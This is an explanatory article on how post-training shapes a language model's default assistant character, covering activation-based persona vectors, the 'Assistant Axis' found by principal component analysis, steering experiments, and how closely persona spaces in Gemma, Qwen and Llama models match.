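# The default assistant character and the shared structure of persona space across language model families

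## What are base models, personas and the default assistant?

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train a base model, which can only continue text. In a second phase, called post-training, they use example dialogues, preferences and rewards to turn the base model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. A post-trained model can still take on other personas, such as a pirate or a judge, if a user asks. Otherwise it speaks as a courteous, well-informed AI helper, and this character is called the default assistant.

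Assistants from rival companies sound rather alike, and the similarity extends to the numbers inside the models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play hundreds of characters, one each from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. A model family is the set of models from one developer that share a line of base models. In all three models, the characters differed most along a range with figures such as bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other, and the default assistant sat near the consultants' end. The three companies trained their models separately, so this similarity needs an explanation.

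### Predicting text, and the people who wrote it

A model handles text as tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. In pre-training, the first phase of training, the model learns to predict the next token in text from the web, books, code and documents. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) puts the amount of text at five to fifty trillion tokens or more. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token it knows. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that token's probability, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. To write text, the system computes the same probabilities, picks a token according to them, adds it to the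 text, and repeats.

Characters matter in this exercise, even though it isn't defined in terms of them, because people wrote most of the text, and it is easier to predict what someone will write next with some idea of who is writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what Linda knows, what David wants and what sort of story this is. Continuing a web forum thread similarly requires keeping track of real people, each with their own goals and manner of writing.

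In this literature, a persona is a character that a model can speak as, with its own traits and way of talking. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define it more strictly as whatever stays the same across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. On this definition, someone who writes formally at work and loosely to friends still has one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the behaviour. They hypothesise that pre-training teaches models to simulate personas. This does not cover everything a base model does, since it also continues price lists and server logs, which have no speaker worth modelling. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) allows for this by referring to "data generating processes" where others refer only to speakers. *The Assistant as a Privileged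 Persona* (2026) points out that a base model's mixture of characters is uneven, so some voices are more probable than others before a prompt gives any clue.

Lambert gives the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was" to two models. Llama 3.1 405B Base completes it with George W. Bush, then continues the same sentence with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a reference page or quiz sheet might. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that Llama model, starts a new sentence, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models name the right president, but the base model treats the prompt as a document to extend, while the post-trained model treats it as a question someone has asked.

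A base model will act as an assistant without further training if its prompt calls for one. Marks and colleagues describe an early method in which developers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made another helpful reply the most probable continuation.

Base models are also increasingly trained on more than raw text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step in the making of one open model from the Allen Institute. After up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, the model goes through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, which includes instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare it for post-training. The result still counts as a base model, though it has already been trained on a good deal of text in which something like an assistant follows instructions.

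### Post-training, stage by stage

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts and good answers, then train the model to predict the answers token by token, using the same loss as in pre-training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* notes that the loss normally covers only the assistant's tokens. The user's words serve as context, so the model isn't directly trained to predict how users talk. If the example answers are patient and tidy and use many headings, the model learns to answer the same way, so the people who write the examples strongly influence the resulting character.

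Preference training comes next. People, or nowadays often another AI model, choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Lambert's example is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, where one answer describes the Apollo program culminating in a lunar landing and the other describes people who built a special rocket. Most people can pick the better answer, though few could write a formula for it.

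Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into a training signal in two steps. Developers first train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the scores account for the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being the choice. The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The quantity to maximise is

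average reward − β × D(new model, reference model)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started from, and β sets the price of moving. Without that second term the model would be free to wander off into whatever odd text happens to please the reward model. The score belongs to the whole answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning corrects each token separately.

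Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Lambert, who has used DPO for several open models, estimates that it is far cheaper and gets about 80 per cent or more of the final performance. Both methods reward the answers that judges prefer, so they favour qualities that judges generally like, such as warmth or caution, whether or not anybody listed them.

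The most recent addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task that a computer can check, such as a math problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests, and receives a reward if the result is correct. A correct solution receives the same reward whether it is rude or polite, so this stage shapes character less, at least directly. However, Ettinger and colleagues extended their version beyond such tasks to general chat.

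*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists the sizes of these stages for Olmo 3 Instruct, the conversational version of Olmo 3: about 2.2 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, then about 260,000 preference pairs, then about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning examples draw on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs, so Olmo 3 Instruct learned part of its manner from another developer's assistants.

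Not all developers follow this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) tracks several open models through the versions released after each stage. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, went through reinforcement learning before DPO, then a last alignment stage. One branch of Olmo 3, RL-Zero, skips example conversations in post-training and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which makes it useful for studying what those conversations contribute.

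### The character and the model

Marks and colleagues distinguish the assistant from the model that produces it. They compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's story. On their account, post-training preserves this relationship and refines one character's temperament, preferences and sense of what it is, until the model reliably produces that character when a user asks a question. They do not claim that the idea is original.

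Some of the evidence Marks and colleagues cite comes from Claude models speaking as if they were human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Such slips make sense if the assistant is assembled from many human voices in the training text. They are weaker evidence for one coherent character, since a model that had only picked up common phrases would also write "our ancestors". Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and leave open whether a model might have aims of its own behind the character.

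Minder and colleagues accept much of this picture but object to its consequences. In their view, the default assistant is the nearest available blend of voices that happened to be in the pre-training text, "lightly anchored by post-training", rather than a character designed for the role. They propose writing the desired persona into the pre-training documents from the start.

Two assistants can differ in wit and warmth and still be close together compared with a ghost or a medieval bard. The measurements in Gemma, Qwen and Llama concern these larger distances. Triantoro, who studies how people work with AI, focuses on the differences between assistants. She argues in *AIs have ‘personalities’* that the human raters at one company shape a fundamentally different character from the raters at another. She points to Claude's written principles, which steer it toward measured replies, and to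 Grok's instructions to be irreverent. Users do notice such differences.

### Activations, directions and steering

Researchers measure a character inside a model using the model's activations. A model is a stack of layers, 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, and each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation gives a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, just as latitude and longitude give a point on a map. Two points are close together if the model is processing similar things.

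If activations are points in a space, a direction is like a compass heading. Researchers often find one by averaging the activations over many cheerful answers, doing the same for gloomy ones, and subtracting the gloomy average from the cheerful one. The result points from gloomy to cheerful. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports patterns of this kind that control character traits and compares them loosely to parts of the brain. The comparison can mislead because a direction has no location of its own, and thousands of numbers may each contribute a little to it. The Assistant Axis is also a direction, pointing from the average of the played characters to the default assistant.

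Cosine similarity tells how nearly two directions agree. For two lists of numbers a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

that is, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows. Think of the hands of a clock. Both at twelve give 1, twelve and three give 0, twelve and six give −1. The length of the hands makes no difference. With thousands of coordinates, two arrows that point at random nearly always come out within a few hundredths of 0, so a value of 0.7 between two directions is a strong agreement even though it would be an unimpressive angle on a clock face.

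All this shows only that a direction correlates with a character. Steering tests whether the direction affects the model's behavior. Researchers choose a direction v and a strength α, then replace each activation h in a layer with h + αv while the model writes. Lu and colleagues instructed Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked for its name. Without steering, it answered that its name was Qwen. When they steered its activations away from the default assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it answered as C-17, a coder who prayed to the god of the code. The prompt was the same each time, so the steering must have caused the change.

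### Why would separate assistants resemble each other?

There are four candidate explanations.

The shared-text explanation is that model families have similar persona spaces because developers pre-train on much the same web pages, books and code. Their base models may therefore learn much the same characters, with helpful professionals in one region of the space and ghosts and tricksters in another. Post-training would then only have to select a position in that existing space. If this is right, the main dimension should be visible in base models before post-training.

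Perhaps default assistants are similar because they do the same job instead. Anyone who answers strangers' questions on every subject does better by being clear, patient and even-tempered, and reference librarians in different countries are fairly similar without copying each other. On this view, two developers who shared no text or methods would still produce assistants with similar characters, and a model trained for another job would have a different character.

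The third possibility is copying, some of which is documented. According to Lambert, the three-step recipe that OpenAI published for InstructGPT in 2022 was the standard for some years. Olmo 3's post-training also included OpenAI material, which shows that developers reuse answers as well as methods. If copying caused the similarity, it should be strongest between models that share a source.

Finally, the similarity may come partly from how it was measured. Lu and colleagues gave all three models the same 275 roles and 240 questions, and used an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, to help write both lists. A list that mixes office jobs with mythical beasts already contains a large split, and any model that has learned what the words mean might reproduce it. If so, different roles and questions would give a different main dimension.

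More than one of these explanations can be true. Human text could supply the dimension, the demands of the job could decide which end of it the assistant occupies, and copying could settle the finer points of manner, while a common list of roles could make the agreement look stronger than it is. Some of the explanations also overlap. When a developer trains a base model on instruction data, as the Olmo team did, a trait that appears before post-training may have come from human writing or from an earlier assistant, and we can't tell which from the base model alone.

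## How is a persona space measured, and what is the Assistant Axis?

All four explanations concern the same measurement. Researchers record a model's activations while it speaks as one character, average them, and repeat this for hundreds of characters. They then find the directions along which the averages differ most. The space those directions span is the model's persona space.

### A trait as the difference between two averages

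The approach began with single traits, in *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). For impoliteness, for example, a language model writes pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's first message. One prompt in each pair asks for harsh answers and the other for polite, respectful ones. The model under study answers the same questions under both prompts, and a judge model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. The persona vector for impoliteness is the average activation over the impolite answers minus the average over the polite ones, the same subtraction as for cheerful and gloomy answers.

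*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) applies this subtraction to behaviours in general and calls it the difference of means. The same model gives both sets of answers, in the same language and to the same questions, so most of what they share cancels out. The resulting vector mainly represents impoliteness, plus anything that tends to come with it. For example, if rude answers are also shorter, the vector will partly measure shortness.

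The method leaves some choices open. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five wordings of each instruction and twenty questions, and keeps an answer only if the judge scores it at least 50 out of 100 on both the trait and coherence. It computes the average over the prompt's tokens, over the answer's tokens, and at the prompt's last token alone. Its experiments use the average over the answer, as do the role measurements described below.

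The activations come from what engineers call the residual stream. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that the layers do not each start afresh but update the same list of numbers in turn. Some steps bring in information from earlier tokens, and others combine what is already there. To find how strongly a given activation h shows a trait, one drops a perpendicular from h onto the trait's direction v and reads off where it lands:

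position of h along v = (h · v) / |v|

This position is called the projection of h onto v.

### Collecting the role vectors

A role such as accountant has no natural opposite, unlike a trait such as politeness, so Lu and colleagues compared each role with the average of all the roles. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose names end with their parameter counts in billions. These were the largest open models their computing resources allowed, though none was a frontier model. They turned off Qwen's option to reason at length before answering.

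Each of the 275 roles had five system prompts, so that the result wouldn't depend on the quirks of one wording. The example given to the prompt-writing model describes a programmer as someone with encyclopaedic knowledge of programming languages in one prompt, someone who loves debugging in another, and someone who explains software libraries at length in a third. Each model studied answered all 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role and 330,000 per model. Because the ghost and the accountant get the same questions, a difference between their averages has to come from the role or from how the model plays it.

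Models don't always play along, so a judge scored every answer from 0 to 3:

| Score | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Refused to answer |
| 1 | Said that it could not be the character, but offered help with related tasks |
| 2 | Identified itself as an AI while showing some of the role's attributes |
| 3 | Played the role fully, for instance without mentioning that it was an AI |

An answer in which Gemma introduces itself as "Judge LawBot, an AI designed to emulate the role of a judge" would score 2. Without this filter, the average for a role that the model tends to refuse would mostly be an average of refusals. The filter can remove many answers. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. The model played its roles fully in 82 per cent of answers in languages common on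 the web, but in only 38 per cent in rare ones.

Lu and colleagues averaged the full performances and the partial ones separately, so a role can yield two vectors. Not every role produced both kinds of performance, so the 275 roles gave 448 role vectors in Gemma, 463 in Qwen and 377 in Llama.

Each role vector is an average of averages. For every answer, take the mean activation m over all its tokens. Then take the mean over the N answers that belong to the role:

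role vector = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

The activation from a single answer reflects the topic as much as the character the model is playing. Averaging activations over hundreds of answers removes most of the topic's effect and leaves mainly the character's, which stays constant. Lu and colleagues computed these averages at every layer but drew their main results from the middle one, layer 32 of 64 in Qwen.

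All the role vectors have much in common simply because one model wrote all the answers in one language. This shared part is removed before the search for directions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), which borrows the procedure, describes this step as subtracting the mean of all the persona vectors from each one. The resulting centred vectors show how each role differs from the average role.

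### Finding the main directions

Principal component analysis takes the centred vectors w₁ to wₙ and finds the direction u, of length 1, for which

(w₁ · u)² + (w₂ · u)² + … + (wₙ · u)²

is as large as possible. Each term is the square of one role's position along u, so the sum is large when the roles lie far apart in that direction. The winning direction is the first principal component, PC1. The second, PC2, is the best direction at right angles to PC1, and so on. Dividing a component's sum by the total over all components gives its share of the variance. A component has no built-in front or back, since u and −u give the same sum, so researchers can choose which end counts as positive.

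The arithmetic is easy to follow in an imaginary model, model A, whose activations contain two numbers instead of several thousand. Model A plays four roles. The consultant's vector is (4, 1), the reviewer's is (3, −1), the bard's is (−3, 1) and the ghost's is (−4, −1). They average to (0, 0), so they are already centred. Measured along the first coordinate alone, the sum of squares is 16 + 9 + 9 + 16 = 50, and along the second it is only 4. The roles also lean very slightly, because the two most extreme ones, the consultant and the ghost, have first and second numbers of the same sign. For a direction tilted by an angle θ from the first coordinate, the sum is

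50 cos²θ + 4 sin²θ + 4 sinθ cosθ

which is largest at about 2.5 degrees, where it reaches 50.09. PC1 of model A is therefore almost the first coordinate, and its share of the variance is 50.09 out of 54, or 93 per cent.

The table also includes model A's default assistant, at (5, 0), which was not used to find the components. A role's loading on a component is the cosine similarity between the role's vector and that component.

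| | Activation | Position on PC1 | Loading on PC1 | Position on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | (4, 1) | 4.04 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Reviewer | (3, −1) | 2.95 | 0.93 | −1.13 |
| Bard | (−3, 1) | −2.95 | −0.93 | 1.13 |
| Ghost | (−4, −1) | −4.04 | −0.98 | −0.83 |
| Default assistant | (5, 0) | 5.00 | 0.999 | −0.22 |

Model A also shows why centring matters. Suppose all of model A's answers shared some feature that added 20 to the second coordinate of every activation. Without centring, the largest sum of squares would lie along that coordinate, which barely separates the roles. Subtracting the average removes the 20 and restores the table above.

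Real role vectors line up less neatly. Covering 70 per cent of their variance took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These numbers are still small compared with the up to 447 directions needed to describe 448 centred vectors exactly. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that they have captured the important dimensions of character, though they suspect that their list of roles misses some.

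They also found that persona space explained between 19.4 and 33.6 per cent of the variance in activations on ordinary chats, depending on the model. The remaining variance, roughly two-thirds or more, presumably includes changes of subject, since a model can move from tax law to cookery without changing character.

### What the components contain, and where the default assistant falls

The analysis doesn't name the directions it finds, so researchers name them by looking at the roles at each end. In Gemma, PC1 is easy to interpret. The five roles with the highest loadings are the engineer, reviewer, planner, detective and evaluator, and the five with the lowest are the bohemian, hermit, wind, wraith and bard. Gemma's PC2 has the amateur, chameleon, presenter, tutor and teacher at one end and the synthesizer, theorist, architect, ecosystem and scout at the other. It might separate roles that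 address an audience from roles that build abstract systems, but the chameleon and the scout do not fit well. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretations of the other components are mainly qualitative.

They ran a parallel analysis on 240 character traits, such as *dramatic* and *acerbic*, using Chen and colleagues' contrasting prompts. The main direction in Qwen's trait space runs from calm, solemn, serious, methodical and conscientious to mercurial, edgy, temperamental, irreverent and manic. Although this analysis used traits instead of roles such as ghost and consultant, the main direction again separates qualities that developers want in an assistant from qualities that they discourage.

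After fixing the components, researchers have the model answer the same questions with no role to play and project its average activation onto each component. If the full range of the roles along PC1 counts as 1, the default assistant lies 0.03 from the end with the engineers and evaluators. A point placed at random on that range would land that close to either end about 6% of the time. On the other components, the default assistant lies between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the exact middle. Model A has the same pattern. Its default assistant lies beyond every role on PC1 but 0.40 of the way from the nearer end on PC2.

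So the default assistant is extreme on PC1 and unremarkable on the other components. Its position on PC1 is more surprising because the procedure found that component using only the played roles, not the default assistant. The role list includes an assistant and several similar professionals, which the default assistant might be expected to resemble. But that resemblance alone would not place them all at one end of the largest component. They could have clustered in the middle, with warriors at one end and monks at the other.

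### The Assistant Axis as a formula

PC1 is the main way in which the played roles differ from one another. The Assistant Axis is the way in which the default assistant differs from the average role:

Assistant Axis = d − (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Here d is the average activation of the default assistant, and v₁ to vₙ are the role vectors from full performances, which the judge scored 3. Like a persona vector, the axis is a difference of means, in this case the default assistant's average activation minus the average role vector. In model A the average role vector is (0, 0), so the axis is (5, 0) − (0, 0) = (5, 0), and its cosine similarity with PC1 is 0.999.

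The agreement between the two directions is an empirical result. The formula does not guarantee it, because it gives an axis for any model, wherever the default assistant is. If model A's default assistant were at (1, 6), the axis would be (1, 6), PC1 would not change, and the cosine between them would drop to 0.21. Model A would still have an Assistant Axis, but that axis would have little to do with the main difference between bards and consultants.

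In the three real models, the cosine between the axis and PC1 was above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer. That is strong agreement for vectors with thousands of coordinates, but it is far from complete. A cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees, and it means that about half of the axis's squared length (0.71²) lies along PC1. The rest reflects ways the default assistant differs from the average role that are not the main way the roles differ from each other. One of these is probably that the default assistant readily says it is an AI. The role answers used in the formula hardly ever do, because the judge does not normally give a 3 to an answer that mentions being an AI.

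The definition of the Assistant Axis varies slightly between sources. Anthropic's summary of the research first introduces PC1 as the Assistant Axis, then defines the axis in a caption as the difference in means. The abstract of the version for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 describes it only as an axis in activation space. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference in means over PC1 because PC1 may not mean the same thing in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier relative of the Llama model in their main study, PC1 did not clearly pick out assistant-like characters, and the default assistant did not lie at one end of it. PC1 also depends on the list of roles. *The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 75 social roles, ranging from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank, and found a PC1 that ran from individuals to large institutions.

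Computing the Assistant Axis takes far less data than Lu and colleagues collected. Yoo and colleagues rebuilt Qwen's axis with 30 randomly chosen roles and 50 questions, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. Two independent runs of this smaller version had a similarity of 0.969 with each other, so nearly all of the small difference from the published axis is sampling noise.

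They also examined the axis with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a direction makes the model more likely to write. They found nouns related to assistance at the assistant end of Qwen's axis and mostly Chinese literary terms at the other end. When they approximated each language's axis as a combination of a few such word directions, the first word chosen was *recommendations* or *policies* in 26 of the 31 languages. The choice of *recommendations* is consistent with a character whose role is to give advice.

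The cosine similarity between each language's axis and the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, with a mean of 0.743. It was generally lower for languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Noise probably doesn't explain the low Swahili figure, since two separate Swahili runs agreed at 0.886. Translation might partly explain it, because GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and questions and no human checked them.

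The length of the axis is the distance between the default assistant and the average role. In Qwen, the axis is 23.17 long in English and 28.25 in Chinese, the longest of any language tested. The Chinese axis has a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one, lower than for any other widely used language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese-speaking assistant may have an extra component of rule-following, related to its evasiveness on political topics in Chinese, but they couldn't test this without Qwen's training data. The published axes come from English prompts, so for Qwen, at least, they describe the assistant that English speakers meet.

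### Steering along the axis

Lu and colleagues then used steering to test whether the axis affects which character a model plays. They chose the 50 roles closest to the default assistant on average across the three models and wrote new system prompts for them. Models often still call themselves an AI when playing such roles, so steering could change how they identify themselves. Under each prompt, they asked the model who it was, what its name was, where it came from, whether it was a large language model, and whether it was role-playing. A judge then classified the speaker in each answer as the AI assistant, a human with a name or a life history, a nonhuman character with a name like Echo, or a mystical voice, with other categories for ambiguous answers and nonsense.

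Steering away from the assistant end of the axis made all three models more likely to take on new identities, such as Qwen's Alex Carter. When playing an economist, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Qwen claimed a human life most often, while Gemma rarely claimed to be human and usually took on nonhuman characters. Llama took on new identities most readily, evenly split between human and nonhuman.

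A stronger push moved Llama and Gemma, and sometimes Qwen, to a theatrical, mystical style. The responses still used imagery from the assigned job but no longer portrayed a person doing it. Gemma, which had introduced itself as an AI emulating a judge, now described itself as "the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". In the role of a statistician, it professed devotion to "the statistical gospel".

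Model A illustrates a possible reason why strong steering might not produce a specific character. Its default assistant is at (5, 0), and steering away from the assistant subtracts from the first number. Subtracting 3 gives (2, 0), which is still on the consultants' side. Subtracting 9 gives (−4, 0), which lies between the bard and the ghost and matches neither. The Assistant Axis points away from the *average* role, so steering backwards along it leads to whatever roles unlike the assistant have in common. Anthropic similarly suggests that the theatrical voice may be shared behaviour at the extreme of average role-playing. Very strong steering also pushes activations outside the model's normal range and can degrade the text, so some of the strangeness may be damage. Results from moderate steering are better evidence, because a fluent economist from São Paulo is a coherent character and the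 prompt never mentioned Brazil.

Steering models toward the assistant end of the axis made them give harmful answers less often when prompts told them to play a character who would.

Lu and colleagues repeated these tests with PC1 in place of the Assistant Axis and got similar results, which is some evidence that the component the two directions share causes much of the effect. The clearest difference was in Qwen, which invented human experiences more often and spoke as a mystic less often when steered along PC1 than when steered along the axis.

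## How similar are the persona spaces of different model families?

Each model has its own persona space. Researchers can't compare directions in two models' spaces by matching activations number by number, partly because the activations differ in length. Each layer computes 4,608 numbers per token in Gemma 2 27B, 5,120 in Qwen 3 32B and 8,192 in Llama 3.3 70B.

A cosine similarity between a direction in Qwen and a direction in Llama would mean nothing even if the two vectors had the same number of entries. Training starts from random parameters and does not fix which position holds which kind of information, so the tenth number might rise with formality in one model and with the presence of French in another. Yoo and colleagues could compare the assistant axes of 31 languages by cosine because all of them came from one model, Qwen 3 32B.

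### Comparing roles instead of numbers

The models do have the roles in common. Lu and colleagues took each role's loading on PC1 separately in each model. The bard then has one number in Qwen and another in Llama, and so does the consultant. They lined up the two lists by role and computed the correlation between them:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (bᵢ − b̄)² )

Here aᵢ is the loading of role i in one model, bᵢ is its loading in the other, and ā and b̄ are the averages of the two lists. The result is the cosine similarity between the lists after subtracting each list's average, and ranges from −1 to 1. Its sign is arbitrary because either end of a component can count as positive. The lists can include only roles that produced a vector in both models, since the judge's filter removes different roles from each.

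A second imaginary model, model B, shows what this comparison can detect. Like model A, it has two numbers per activation and plays the same four roles, but its roles differ mostly in the second number rather than the first, as in model A.

| | Activation in A | Loading on A's PC1 | Activation in B | Loading on B's PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | (4, 1) | 0.98 | (1, 3) | 0.93 |
| Reviewer | (3, −1) | 0.93 | (−1, 4) | 0.98 |
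| Bard | (−3, 1) | −0.93 | (1, −4) | −0.98 |
| Ghost | (−4, −1) | −0.98 | (−1, −3) | −0.93 |

Model B's PC1 lies about 2.5 degrees from the second coordinate axis and at right angles to model A's PC1, so the cosine between them is 0. The two models' loadings still correlate at r = 0.999. Both lists of loadings average zero, so the numerator of the correlation is 4 × 0.9798 × 0.9341 = 3.661 and the denominator is 2 × (0.9798² + 0.9341²) = 3.665.

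The 0.999 correlation is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. In model A the consultant has a higher loading than the reviewer, and the ghost is further out than the bard. In model B both orders are reversed, so a correlation computed on the ranks alone would be only 0.6. The gap between the two professionals and the two fantastical figures produces nearly all of the correlation, and any two models with consultants on one side and ghosts on the other would score about as high. With 275 roles the lists have many more chances to disagree, but a high correlation can still hide disagreement about which of two professionals is more assistant-like.

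### What the three models share

For roles, the correlation on PC1 was above 0.92 for every pair of models, so a straight-line prediction from one model's loadings accounts for about 85 per cent or more of the variance in another's. The similarity falls quickly on later components. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with their 240 character traits, and the table gives both sets of results.

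| | Gemma and Qwen | Gemma and Llama | Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles, PC1 | above 0.92 | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Roles, PC2 | below 0.61 | below 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Roles, PC3 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.56 |
| Traits, PC1 | 0.93 | above 0.81 | above 0.81 |
| Traits, PC2 | above 0.70 | above 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Traits, PC3 | above 0.72 | above 0.72 | 0.91 |

The roles at the two ends of PC1 give a more concrete picture.

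| | Five roles furthest from the assistant's end | Five roles nearest the assistant's end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | bohemian, hermit, wind, wraith, bard | engineer, reviewer, planner, detective, evaluator |
| Qwen 3 32B | bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor | evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant |
| Llama 3.3 70B | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant |

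The evaluator and the reviewer are near the assistant's end in all three models. No role appears at the far end in all three, and Qwen and Llama share none of their five roles there. Llama's are mostly supernatural, while Qwen's are restless or unreliable people, so "fantastical" is a loose name for that end. These roles are alike mainly in being ones nobody would consult for a balanced assessment.

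Gemma's row comes from an appendix in which Lu and colleagues compare Gemma's base and post-trained models. Their main comparison of the three families lists different roles for Gemma, with the trickster and the prophet at one end and the analyst and the forecaster at the other. The appendix gives that same list for the base model, so either one of the tables is mislabeled or the main comparison used the base model's components. The choice of list probably matters little for PC1, because both lists separate the same two kinds of role.

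Qwen and Llama are still similar on PC2. Collective beings such as the swarm, the hive and the egregore (an occult term for a group mind) are at one end, and the teenager, the amateur and the procrastinator are at the other. Gemma's PC2 seems to run from informal or creative roles to systematic ones, such as the theorist. On PC3, Qwen and Llama also differ. Qwen's runs from caregivers and healers to hackers and spies, while Llama's runs from idealists and evangelists to the robot and the mathematician. Gemma's PC3 matches neither, separating solitary scholars and artists from teachers and tutors. Lu and colleagues put question marks after several of their names for these components. All three models received the same roles and questions, so shared inputs do not by themselves make every component match.

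Pairing components by rank may understate the similarity between models. Principal component analysis orders components by how much variance they explain, and Gemma's second component could correspond to Llama's fifth. The two models' second components would then correlate weakly even if both models contained both dimensions.

The correlations also don't measure how much of the variance among role vectors PC1 explains in each model. Gemma needs only four components to explain 70 per cent of that variance, so its PC1 must explain at least 17.5 per cent. Llama needs 19, so its PC1 is guaranteed to explain only about 4 per cent. The true shares may be much higher, but two models can order their roles the same way along PC1 and still differ in how much those roles vary along other components.

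### Traits

Each trait vector, like the persona vector for impoliteness, is the difference between two averages, one from 2,400 answers under prompts that encouraged the trait and one from 2,400 under prompts that discouraged it. Lu and colleagues kept a trait only if at least ten pairs of answers differed by at least 50 points on the judge's 100-point scale. Nearly all the traits passed, leaving 239 components in Gemma and 240 each in Qwen and Llama. Gemma and Qwen need four components to cover 70 per cent of the variance and Llama needs seven, so Llama again has the most spread-out space.

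Conscientiousness is near the assistant-like end of PC1 in all three models. In Gemma, methodical, calm and moderate are also at that end, and edgy, whimsical and mercurial are at the other. Qwen's list is similar. Llama's traits are more social, with diplomatic and supportive at one end and petty and bitter at the other. Lu and colleagues gave components a common name only where they correlated at 0.85 or more, so they describe PC1 as running from regulated to reactive in Gemma and Qwen, and from agreeable to antagonistic in Llama.

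Beyond PC1, the families match better on traits than on roles. In both Qwen and Llama, PC2 runs from literal, grounded traits to metaphorical, artistic ones, and PC3 runs from accessible to erudite. Gemma's components differ somewhat, but the correlations between models are at least 0.70 for each of the top three trait components.

One possible reason for the similarity is that people use trait words in a fairly regular way. Someone who describes a colleague as methodical is more likely to add "calm" than "manic", and a model trained on human writing would pick up that pattern. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) built trait vectors in Qwen 2.5 7B from pairs of contrasting behaviours and found that their arrangement aligned strongly with the structure recovered from millions of human impressions of personality. If other families match the same human structure,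 they will also match each other. However, the study's result comes from one small Qwen model, so extending it to other families is still a guess.

### Where the default assistants differ

The default assistant sits at the same end of PC1 in all three models, but its nearest neighbours vary. Lu and colleagues measured the cosine between each default assistant's average activation and every role and trait vector. The generalist is among the five closest roles in every model. The closest traits are these:

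| | Closest traits | Most distant traits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganized |
| Qwen | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy |
| Llama | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

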